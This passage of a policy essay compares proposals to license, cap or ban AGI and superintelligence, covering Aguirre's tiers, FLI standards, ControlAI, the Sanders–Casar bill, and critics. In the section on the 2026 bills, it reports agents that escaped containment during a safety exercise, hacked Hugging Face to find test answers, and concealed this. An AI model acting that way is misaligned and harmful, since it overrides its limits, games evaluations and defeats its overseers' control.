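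Many useful systems would fall between these cases. Aguirre suggests that a developer with a fixed computation budget might spend half of it on general training and half on a few specialised skills. The resulting system would be superhuman at those skills and nearly human-level in general ability. Such a system would be hard to call narrow, so its developer would probably have to show that it was passive or guarantee its safety.

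Aguirre says that a system with some autonomy needs a different kind of bound, namely guarantees that limit its scope of action. He uses "guarantee" to mean a probability and a reason to believe it. An example is the chance that an agent makes an unauthorised payment, supported by measured failure rates for the software that blocks such payments.

The permitted failure rate also needs a unit, such as breaches per action or per year. Suppose a developer shows that an agent leaves its permitted scope at most once in a million actions. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 1 percent a day but about 97 percent over a year. A thousand copies would average ten breaches a day. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total risk from everything the company runs, rather than the risk per action, and the permitted failure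 rate per action would have to fall as use of the product grew.

Aguirre also wants people to remain closely involved in what a system does and not delegate key decisions to it. One way to do this is to build a large system from separate parts, none of them close to AGI, that exchange information in a form people can follow. The whole system could be general and highly capable. But a regulator would have to judge the whole system as well as its parts, and might find that the whole system had all three properties that the parts lacked.

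### Licences in five tiers

Aguirre's fourth measure is a licensing system. It sorts AI into five tiers, largely by how many of the three properties are strong.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
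| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan by the national authority | A safety case guaranteeing bounded risk of major harm, as well as cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
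| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

RT-3 would allow a company to train AGI once the national authority had approved a plan, and to release it with a safety case that guaranteed bounded risk. Only RT-4 is an outright prohibition, and it would last until countries agreed to lift it.

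It is less clear when the evidence is due. In his chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre says that the top of the licensing system should require quantitative guarantees before development. The table requires only a plan at that stage and leaves the guarantee until release. A company following the table could therefore build an AGI first and look for the guarantee afterwards, with the finished system in its data centre. Aguirre warns against this situation in his argument about pressure, leaks and theft.

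The wording of RT-4 is also ambiguous. *Keep the Future Human* applies it to any model that "also" exceeds a cap, which could mean only models already in RT-3. But Aguirre's chapter applies the caps to AI systems in general, so a large enough protein model would be illegal too.

He would not exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Inspectors should assume that somebody will remove any safeguard that can be removed. He would also make exceptions to the counting of properties. For example, he would probably put an expert system for virology in a higher tier, because it could be very dangerous even if it were narrow and passive.

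### Sorting some known systems

AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in RT-1. Its training used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4's did. GPT-4 is strong only in generality, so it is also in RT-1, though OpenAI would have had to report its computation.

Aguirre names o3 as an example of strong intelligence. It is presumably strong in generality too, as a general-purpose model, which would put it in RT-2. OpenAI would have had to register it before training and produce a safety case and audits before release. MuZero is also an example of both properties, so a game-playing program is in the same tier as a model that can answer doctoral-level science questions. A self-driving car that learns to drive as well as an expert moves up from RT-1 to RT-2, although it has probably become safer. The number of strong properties is evidently a rough guide to danger,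 and regulators would probably need more exceptions than the one Aguirre makes for virology.

### A general agent in late 2026

The best public agents have changed a great deal since Aguirre drew up the tiers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take to complete it. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take the expert five hours, though the model may finish sooner.

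In March 2026, Cotra reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had reached about five. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models were still improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the November update added tasks that would take people far longer.

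Such figures are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the test tasks are much "cleaner" than ordinary paid work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

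The dispute makes little difference to Aguirre's test of autonomy. Even a fortieth of 12 hours is 18 minutes, long enough for a programmer to take many steps. A trading bot already counts as strongly autonomous, so an agent that can plan, write and test a program without help surely does too.

These agents are also general, since they run on the same kind of broadly trained model as GPT-4. Their intelligence is more debatable. METR found them weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

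Under Aguirre's definition, "full" AGI must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, and these results suggest that the agents of late 2026 don't. But the tiers require only expert performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and Aguirre thought o3 had already reached that level. By his own examples, a leading agent is strong in all three properties and belongs in RT-3. Its developer would have needed approval before training it and a safety case with guaranteed bounds before selling it. The gate would therefore already apply to products on the market that fall short of the full AGI he most wants to stop.

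It is harder to establish whether such an agent also exceeds the training cap. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computation, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half the cap. Grok 4 was already the largest known run in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

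Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run twice as large as Grok 4's would follow about five months later, and by December 2026 the largest runs would use more than three times the cap. Either growth has slowed or developers have stopped publishing the figures. The second is at least partly true, since the RAND question describes exact totals as often proprietary. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's computation from its performance, but a regulator could hardly prosecute a company on such an estimate.

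Some leading agents have therefore probably passed 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. Aguirre's accounting rule makes this more likely because it also counts computation inherited from earlier models. An agent that exceeded the cap would move from RT-3 to RT-4, and no safety case could make it legal until an international agreement lifted the cap.

### The Future of Life Institute's version

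On 6 February 2025, about a month before the March edition of Aguirre's essay, the Future of Life Institute proposed the same five tiers as legal standards in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*. The paper uses almost the same definitions and the same caps as the essay, but leaves out the liability scheme. It compares the tiers to the five classes of controlled drugs in US law and to Anthropic's safety levels for its own models. It puts AlphaFold and GPT-3 in Tier 1 and o3 in Tier 2.

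The institute's standards are stricter than Aguirre's at several points. A Tier 1 system always needs a safety audit by national authorities before release, whereas Aguirre's table lists a safety case only as something that may be necessary. In Tier 2, the authorities must approve a numerical limit on the risk of major harm. The institute models this on nuclear power, for which it says US regulators require a study showing that the annual risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. RT-4 depends on computation alone, without an ambiguous "also".

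The largest difference is in Tier 3. Aguirre would accept a safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and the evidence could in principle be statistical. The Future of Life Institute requires a mathematical proof that the AGI meets its specifications, including that it will never resist being turned off. For the late-2026 agent, the developer would have to prove how a very large neural network behaves instead of completing a demanding risk assessment. The institute expects developers to avoid having to do this by having AI write ordinary code that performs the same task and comes with a proof.

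The institute also defines Tool AI differently from Aguirre, whose definition excludes AI that combines all three properties. The institute calls any AI a tool if people can control it with a level of assurance that matches its tier, so an AGI would count as a tool if its developer could prove that people had such control.

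## How openly the proposals say that they are bans

The title of the Future of Life Institute's February 2025 paper mentions standards and tools but no prohibition, although the paper's top tier is a prohibition. Anyone who asks a legislature for a bounded-operation rule has to decide how much to say about what it would stop. Authors can state a ban as their aim, predict one and welcome it, accept it as a drawback, or deny that their rule amounts to one. The same author often takes different positions on superintelligence, AGI and the general models people already use, so a single label for each text would hide those differences.

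### Three versions of Aguirre's essay

Aguirre first published his essay in November 2023 as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. In the subtitle, he promised to explain how and why people should choose "to not develop superhuman general-purpose artificial intelligence". In September 2024 he shortened the main title to *Close the Gates* and added the phrase "keep the future human" to the subtitle. By March 2025 he had made that phrase the main title. In the new subtitle, he still urged readers to "Close the Gates to AGI and Superintelligence", but also promised to say what they should build instead.

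The latest main title is the mildest of the three. Hardly anyone would object to keeping the future human, and someone who read only those four words wouldn't learn that Aguirre wanted to stop anything. But the full title names a wider target than the first one did, because "superhuman" AI has to outdo people, while full AGI, as Aguirre defines it in 2025, need only match the best of them. Aguirre is equally plain in the executive summary, where he argues for closing the gates to "smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI" and says that humanity can "decide not to build our replacement".

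Aguirre's stated aim is to ban superintelligence, but his position on AGI is less clear. *How to not build AGI* introduces his four measures as provisions to "implement and maintain prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence". A little earlier in the same chapter, he describes a softer ban, which he predicts and welcomes. Strict liability would put a company's own leaders at risk, and the default outcome "is likely (and hopefully!) for companies to simply not develop full AGI" until they can make it trustworthy, safe and controllable. Yet one tier of his licensing system, RT-3, would let a national authority approve AGI.

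The three positions are compatible if the prohibition is conditional. Nobody would be allowed to build AGI now, liability would discourage companies from trying, and RT-3 would be how a developer who eventually learns to control AGI could get permission to build it. Aguirre does write that people may later choose to create "some form of genuinely controllable AGI", provided they decide with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after a worldwide discussion. He doesn't seem to expect an application soon, since the executive summary describes the kind of superhuman general-purpose AI that companies are pursuing as "inherently uncontrollable".

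Aguirre's scheme still differs from ordinary product regulation. By writing "hopefully", he tells AI companies that he hopes they will stay away from full AGI, at least for now. An agency that tests new medicines doesn't hope that drug companies will stop inventing them.

He also has a practical reason for using softer measures against AGI than against superintelligence. He thinks people will never all agree on whether AGI exists. A compute cap would avoid that dispute, but unless it were quite low, it would probably not prevent AGI powerful enough to do serious damage. A ban would need a precise definition of AGI, and he uses liability and licensing in place of one. This is a more innocent explanation for the softer measures than a wish to disguise the ban.

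Aguirre's training cap might now forbid some successors to the general models in use when he wrote, though he didn't set out to ban those earlier models. He had warned that better algorithms might require the caps to become "even tighter", and he accepts a ban on such successors as a drawback of his proposal.

### ControlAI's plan and its later campaign

ControlAI openly called for prohibiting superintelligence from the start, though the prohibition was one of several measures in *A Narrow Path*. Its campaign has since concentrated on the prohibition. The group writes on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, "We can prevent this risk by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI".

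Miotti's articles have taken the same course. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), published in TIME, defined superintelligence as AI that "outperforms humans across all cognitive tasks". Miotti followed it in June 2026 with *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). On 23 September, TIME published Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), whose summary line urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The headline now includes the word "prohibit", which had previously appeared as an item in a long plan.

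The change in emphasis makes ControlAI's campaign more candid about superintelligence but less informative about less capable AI. Under Miotti's 2025 definition, AI isn't superintelligent if it only equals people, or if it beats them at nearly everything but still judges philosophical arguments badly. The plan would restrict both kinds of AI through the safety case and the licences, but the slogan doesn't mention these restrictions. A supporter who wants to ban only machines that surpass everyone at everything may not expect the plan to stop an OpenAI engineer from asking ChatGPT to repair training code.

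The show notes for the Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Miotti, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, describe the target differently, as AI systems that can "outsmart and overpower humans". That definition depends on what a system could do to people. A system that could overpower a government but wrote worse novels than a good novelist would meet this definition but not the first.

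The 2024 plan comes closest to accepting a ban on AGI as a downside. Miotti is willing to lose general systems that fail the bounds rule, though he doesn't present the rule as a way to abolish general systems. He also plays down the loss by predicting that AI would automate most labour even during the pause.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence declaration that openly calls for a ban. It begins, "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and makes lifting the prohibition conditional on strong support from the public and wide agreement among scientists that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter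 on AI safety.

The sentence itself mentions neither bounds nor tools. Tools appear in the introductory paragraph of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opens with the hope that "innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". That paragraph also describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's accompanying press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, goes further and describes tools fuelling a "pro-human AI renaissance". Signatories didn't have to agree that tools could replace general AI, or that the law should require developers to demonstrate limits.

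"Controllably" is the closest the sentence comes to a bounded-operation test, but the Statement's conditions don't depend on any one company's evidence. If a company produced excellent evidence that it could control its superintelligence, a bounded-operation rule would let it proceed. The Statement would keep the prohibition until scientists in general agreed that superintelligence could be developed controllably and the public wanted it, so public opposition alone could keep the prohibition in force. Once both conditions held, the prohibition would end for everyone, including a careless company with no evidence about its own system, so governments would still need a standard.

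Readers have disagreed about what to call a conditional prohibition. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the text as an unequivocal call for "a global ban", in contrast to the temporary pause the institute had requested in 2023. The Center for AI Safety used the word "moratorium". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the text sets no date and the moratorium would be permanent if the conditions were never met.

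The Statement takes no position on human-level AGI or on current models. A person could sign it and still want OpenAI to build a machine as capable as its best researcher. This probably helped the Statement attract so many signatures, but it also means that those signatures are not evidence of support for Aguirre's or ControlAI's stricter measures.

### The bills of autumn 2026

A year later, legislators took up the demand. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the bills in Washington and London to fears that powerful systems were escaping human control. Those fears had some basis. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to look for the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

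Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, cited the incident when he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence and, separately, "temporarily pause" advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, the day Miotti's article appeared in TIME.

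*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The alternative definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

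Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognition, so their ban would include AGI as most people understand it. ControlAI would prohibit only AI that surpasses people. Press reports left out the words "match or": Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both described a ban on AI that "exceeds" human cognition.

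The definition might cover products already on the market, since the summary doesn't specify which humans a system must match. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems "have reached parity with typical humans across a wide variety of tasks". Those systems could already count as superintelligence if a court compared them with the typical person, but even the agents of late 2026 might not if it compared them with the best experts in every field. Billions of dollars would depend on the court's choice, because a paused project could resume once the regulator had written its rules, while a superintelligent system would face destruction under the new agency's supervision.

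A further clause covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call reported that others include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions.

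Reason argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading AI. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another of the listed traits. The objection is strong, but a company's lawyers could reply that a model that automates many research tasks may not automate the whole process, and that a court would rule on the text of the act before it turned to a press release. Few executives would want to test that reply, because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, by Reason's account, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

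Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. He is right about narrow systems, which should have none of the six traits. His assurance is less helpful to people who use general chatbots at work, because current chatbots can certainly deceive people. The sponsors are open about their intent to pause the most advanced systems, but they say much less about whether the permanent ban might also cover them.

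In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then does the same. He suggested a smaller measure on this subject for the new Congress, a "skinny bill" that some Republicans might support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, but Reason notes that the bill uses the term once and never defines it. A short bill would need a clearer definition, and so does ControlAI's own ban on AI improving AI.

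The word "ban" has been just as prominent in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's bill. The government replied that this was not the right approach. ControlAI's draft for that bill is considerably milder on precursors than the American one, because it would restrict them rather than ban them.

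The campaign continued through the autumn. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, recommended that Britain first prohibit superintelligence at home and then recruit other countries. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru member of parliament, planned to ask for binding rules and an international agreement in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). Ministers have not changed their position. A written answer of 28 September (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) says existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" and doesn't mention a prohibition.

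The table places the main texts by what their authors have said. The practical effect could be wider.

| Text | Superintelligence | AGI | General models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's essay, March 2025 | Ban is the stated aim | Ban is the stated aim, and also a predicted and welcome result of liability | No ban intended; later models may be a cost of tighter caps |
| ControlAI's plan, 2024 | Ban is the stated aim | Ban accepted as a cost where developers can't show bounds | Miotti plays down any loss |
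| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Ban is the stated aim, with two conditions for lifting it | No position | No position |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Permanent ban is the stated aim | Included in the definition of superintelligence | Temporary pause on the most advanced is a stated aim; Casar denies that it covers all AI |

### Whether a standard hides a ban

The case for asking for a standard rather than a ban is mainly political. People who disagree about the danger of AGI can support the same test, because those who think AGI is safe should expect a good developer to pass, while those who think it is deadly should expect every developer to fail. Governments also already set standards for aircraft and medicines, whereas a ban on a technology that investors value in the trillions looks radical.

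There is some evidence that a ban puts off potential allies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but didn't endorse their bill, and told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had failed to agree even on milder rules.

Other evidence suggests that openly proposing a ban can attract support. The text with the most signatures calls for a prohibition in its first few words. More than 70 British lawmakers have supported a ban, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the American one. A ban is also much easier to explain in a sentence than a safety case. Proposing standards instead might not have persuaded the British government, because ministers who want existing regulators to deal with AI at the point of use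 would presumably also reject a new test before development.

Polling leaves unclear whether the public wants a ban or a safety standard. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a survey in which 64 percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it was proven safe, while 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. Waiting for proof of safety amounts to a ban if a respondent thinks proof is impossible, but to a standard if they think it is likely. The survey shows that the public is uneasy, but campaigners for either approach could claim the 64 percent.

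The argument against relying on a standard is that it may look like a trick once people see its effect. A legislator who voted for a safety test and later learned that no general model could pass it might well feel deceived and vote to weaken it. A rejected company could quote "(and hopefully!)" in court as a sign that the test's designers had never wanted anyone to pass. An open ban might lose the first vote, but legislators who supported it would know what effect it would have.

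A critic who accuses an author of concealment has to show that the author expected the rule to stop general AI and hid this from the people whose support he wanted. Aguirre's sentence about liability is good evidence that he expected this, but it is also strong evidence that he did not hide it, because he published it in the chapter that sets out the measures, which is titled *How to not build AGI*. ControlAI has called for a prohibition on superintelligence since 2024. The Future of Life Institute's paper on standards has the least informative title of all, but it states the prohibition in its top tier, and eight months later the institute put the word "prohibition" at the front of the Statement.

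The charge is stronger when it concerns how far a ban would extend. The American bill's title describes a ban on superintelligence, but its definition includes AI that only equals people, and a single precursor trait is enough to make a weaker system illegal. ControlAI's slogan leaves out the bounds rule, which would account for most of the restrictions on models below superintelligence. Both groups have published the details, but most voters and many legislators will know only the title or the slogan, and they may reasonably believe that the ban covers only a machine nobody has built yet.

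Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute helped prevent this misunderstanding by sorting named systems, such as GPT-4 and o3, into their tiers. Legislators considering a ban or a standard could ask its sponsors for a similar list of the products on sale at the time that notes which ones would have to shut down.

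## Critics who oppose stopping general-purpose AI

Some critics would oppose a ban on general-purpose AI even if its sponsors listed every product it would stop. Most accept that AI can be harmful, but they argue that a ban would make people give up too much, and hand governments a dangerous amount of power, to avoid risks that could be handled in other ways.

Dean Ball has made several of these objections. He helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In late 2025 he debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, on whether to ban superintelligence. The debate appeared on Liron Shapira's podcast as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

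### What people would lose

Aguirre writes in *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead of AGI, that people "may lose surprisingly little" by forgoing it. He argues that they have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that many of the best systems for scientific prediction or speech recognition are narrow and need far less computation than his caps allow. Such tools would help scientists without replacing them, and he sees no need for an AI nuclear physicist when the world already has human ones.

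He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He would accept the delay because people can still build AGI later, once someone can guarantee its safety, and almost everyone will then share the benefits. If they rush and lose control, they may not get a second chance. But "almost everyone" leaves out many people, including those with incurable cancer today, who gain nothing from a cure that arrives 20 years late.

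Ball thinks a ban would also stop systems that pose little danger. In the debate, he described a model he expected to exist by about 2030. It would have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences (including AI research), and become better than any human at programming and legal reasoning. He saw no reason it would try to take over the world. Yet a law that defined superintelligence broadly enough to cover a dangerous system would probably cover this one too.

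General models were already strong at mathematics when Ball said this. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. General models have since helped settle open research problems.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether leading agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers also agree that clinical trials, which take years, limit the speed of medical progress more than drug discovery does. If so, using weaker tools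 to discover drugs would delay cures less than it first appears, which supports Aguirre's case.

Tegmark replies that critics wrongly treat the choice as one between more AI and less. He would push ahead with controllable tools, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save more than a million lives a year. But the models that solved the Olympiad problems were general, not narrow tools like AlphaFold. By Aguirre's tests, the leading agents of late 2026 probably belong in RT-3, the tier for AGI, and could not be sold without guaranteed bounds. If scientists come to depend on such agents, closing the gates would hinder their work more than he expects.

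Aguirre concedes in a footnote that even a narrow task can require broad knowledge. Driving looks narrow, and a fairly small system can do it tolerably well, but driving reliably enough to be safe requires a good deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests designs between the narrow and the fully general. How much people would lose by stopping general-purpose AI depends on how general regulators would allow those designs to be.

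### Who would decide which AI may exist

Ball is more worried about the licensing body than about the AI. In his debate with Tegmark, he argued that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculation alone, and have to build at least large parts of it and study them in confinement. If the law allows only an approved group to do this, that group would, in his view, have a monopoly, and it might be a cartel of governments. ControlAI's proposed international laboratory, GUARD, which could reserve some results for governments, comes close to what he describes.

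Ball most wants to avoid a state in which a few people control a tool of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has almost no say in its own life. He thinks licensing would make this substantially more likely.

Ball also expects a licensing body to drift from its original purpose. He wouldn't support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but the results wouldn't worry him, because he expects all nine justices to vote no. He thinks a panel of union representatives and other interested parties, instructed to consider jobs and the economy, might well block a useful model. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, but answered that people can decide to have safety standards before they decide what to put in them. He would gladly start with one light requirement, that a company make a good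 quantitative case that its system would not overthrow the US government.

Ball drew a real example from events in June 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a supposedly voluntary testing programme for leading models. Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that it had effectively become a licensing system. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Ball adds that nobody builds a hundred-billion-dollar data centre to serve whichever hundred companies the government approves (quoted in Willison, 2026). He has since moved to OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for a company that such restrictions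 would hurt.

The episode shows how easily officials can use a testing programme to grant permission selectively. A law with a published standard would give them less discretion, because any company that met the standard could proceed. The amount of discretion left would depend on the law. Under ControlAI's plan, the regulator's board would choose the list of dangerous capabilities and the strength of evidence required. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which Del Schlangen mocks in Reason as a predictable way for politicians to save humanity.

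Aguirre replies that AGI would concentrate power more than any regulator would. It can replace individuals and whole groups of people, so a company or government that controls it no longer needs their cooperation. If nobody controls it, the AGI holds the power. He therefore regards stopping AGI as the first step against concentration. As later steps, he suggests publicly owned or nonprofit AI, payments to the people whose data train the models, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

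This is a good answer to someone who would let one company build AGI and keep it. It is weaker against critics who expect many companies to sell similar systems, since customers could then switch and rivals could keep one another in check. Aguirre doubts that freely downloadable models would achieve this. Anyone can strip out their safeguards, and he notes that free operating systems haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. Even if he is right about open models, the danger Ball describes remains, because someone would still have to enforce the limits, perhaps for decades, and could be tempted to exempt friends.

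### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the advocates have chosen the wrong remedy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they had redesigned their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because companies must build products, change how people work and learn which errors matter.

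They also call AI a tool that people can and should control. Unlike Aguirre and ControlAI, they apply the word to very general systems and expect people to keep control without drastic laws. Their methods include audits, monitoring, least privilege and automatic shut-offs, many of which a developer might also cite in a safety case. They want companies to use these controls where they deploy AI, rather than have a regulator decide in advance which models may exist.

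Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including requirements for a licence to build or distribute it. A bounded-operation rule belongs in this group because it requires permission. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer "resilience", a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Critics give the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password. The criminal collects personal details from social media, asks a model to write a friendly email, and uses the stolen password to break in. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email, and a marketing department might make the same request. Its developer can't rule out phishing without making the model useless for ordinary correspondence. A developer who had to show that a general model will never assist a crime would face the same difficulty.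 Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they also stop criminals who write their own emails.

Licensing could also make society more fragile. If only a few companies can obtain licences, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses that model. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows this way in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would have the access they need for safety work. If someone stole a restricted model, a country that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

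Narayanan and Kapoor argue for avoiding restrictions partly on moral grounds. They believe a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They include among these the belief that an AI might turn against humanity, a risk they call "speculative", meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the matter. They doubt that experts will resolve the question of AI as clearly. If they are right, the *Statement on Superintelligence* makes its prohibition conditional on a scientific consensus that will probably never come, and the prohibition would be permanent.

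These critics concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that releasing powerful models freely might unleash one. Most of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help in either case. An advocate of a ban could accept them all, but the two sides disagree about whether anything more is necessary.

Tegmark argued in the debate that learning from mistakes works only when people survive them. Societies let people drive cars, counted the deaths and added seatbelts, but no government would sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and wait to see what happened. He would keep the traditional approach for most AI, including AlphaFold and self-driving cars, and demand proof of safety in advance only above some level of danger. According to the guest commentary for RUSI, the world has avoided nuclear disaster partly through luck, which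 people can't count on with a technology beyond their control.

Some critics of a ban on general-purpose AI also reject the view that AI is a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool, but may be right about policy. In its view, AI is so unusual that the West can't safely slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

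Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary. It restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. A bounded-operation rule has the first feature, and it has the second where the danger is misuse by customers. It would not have the third if a legislature passed it after an open debate. Schlangen's complaint in Reason that the American bill bans systems for what they could do, rather than for harm they have done, is about the first feature.

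The essay also cites earlier attempts to restrict dual-use technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, but courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. These cases show that governments can overreact to a new technology, but they are less useful as a guide to AI because AI might act against everyone's wishes and encryption software could not.

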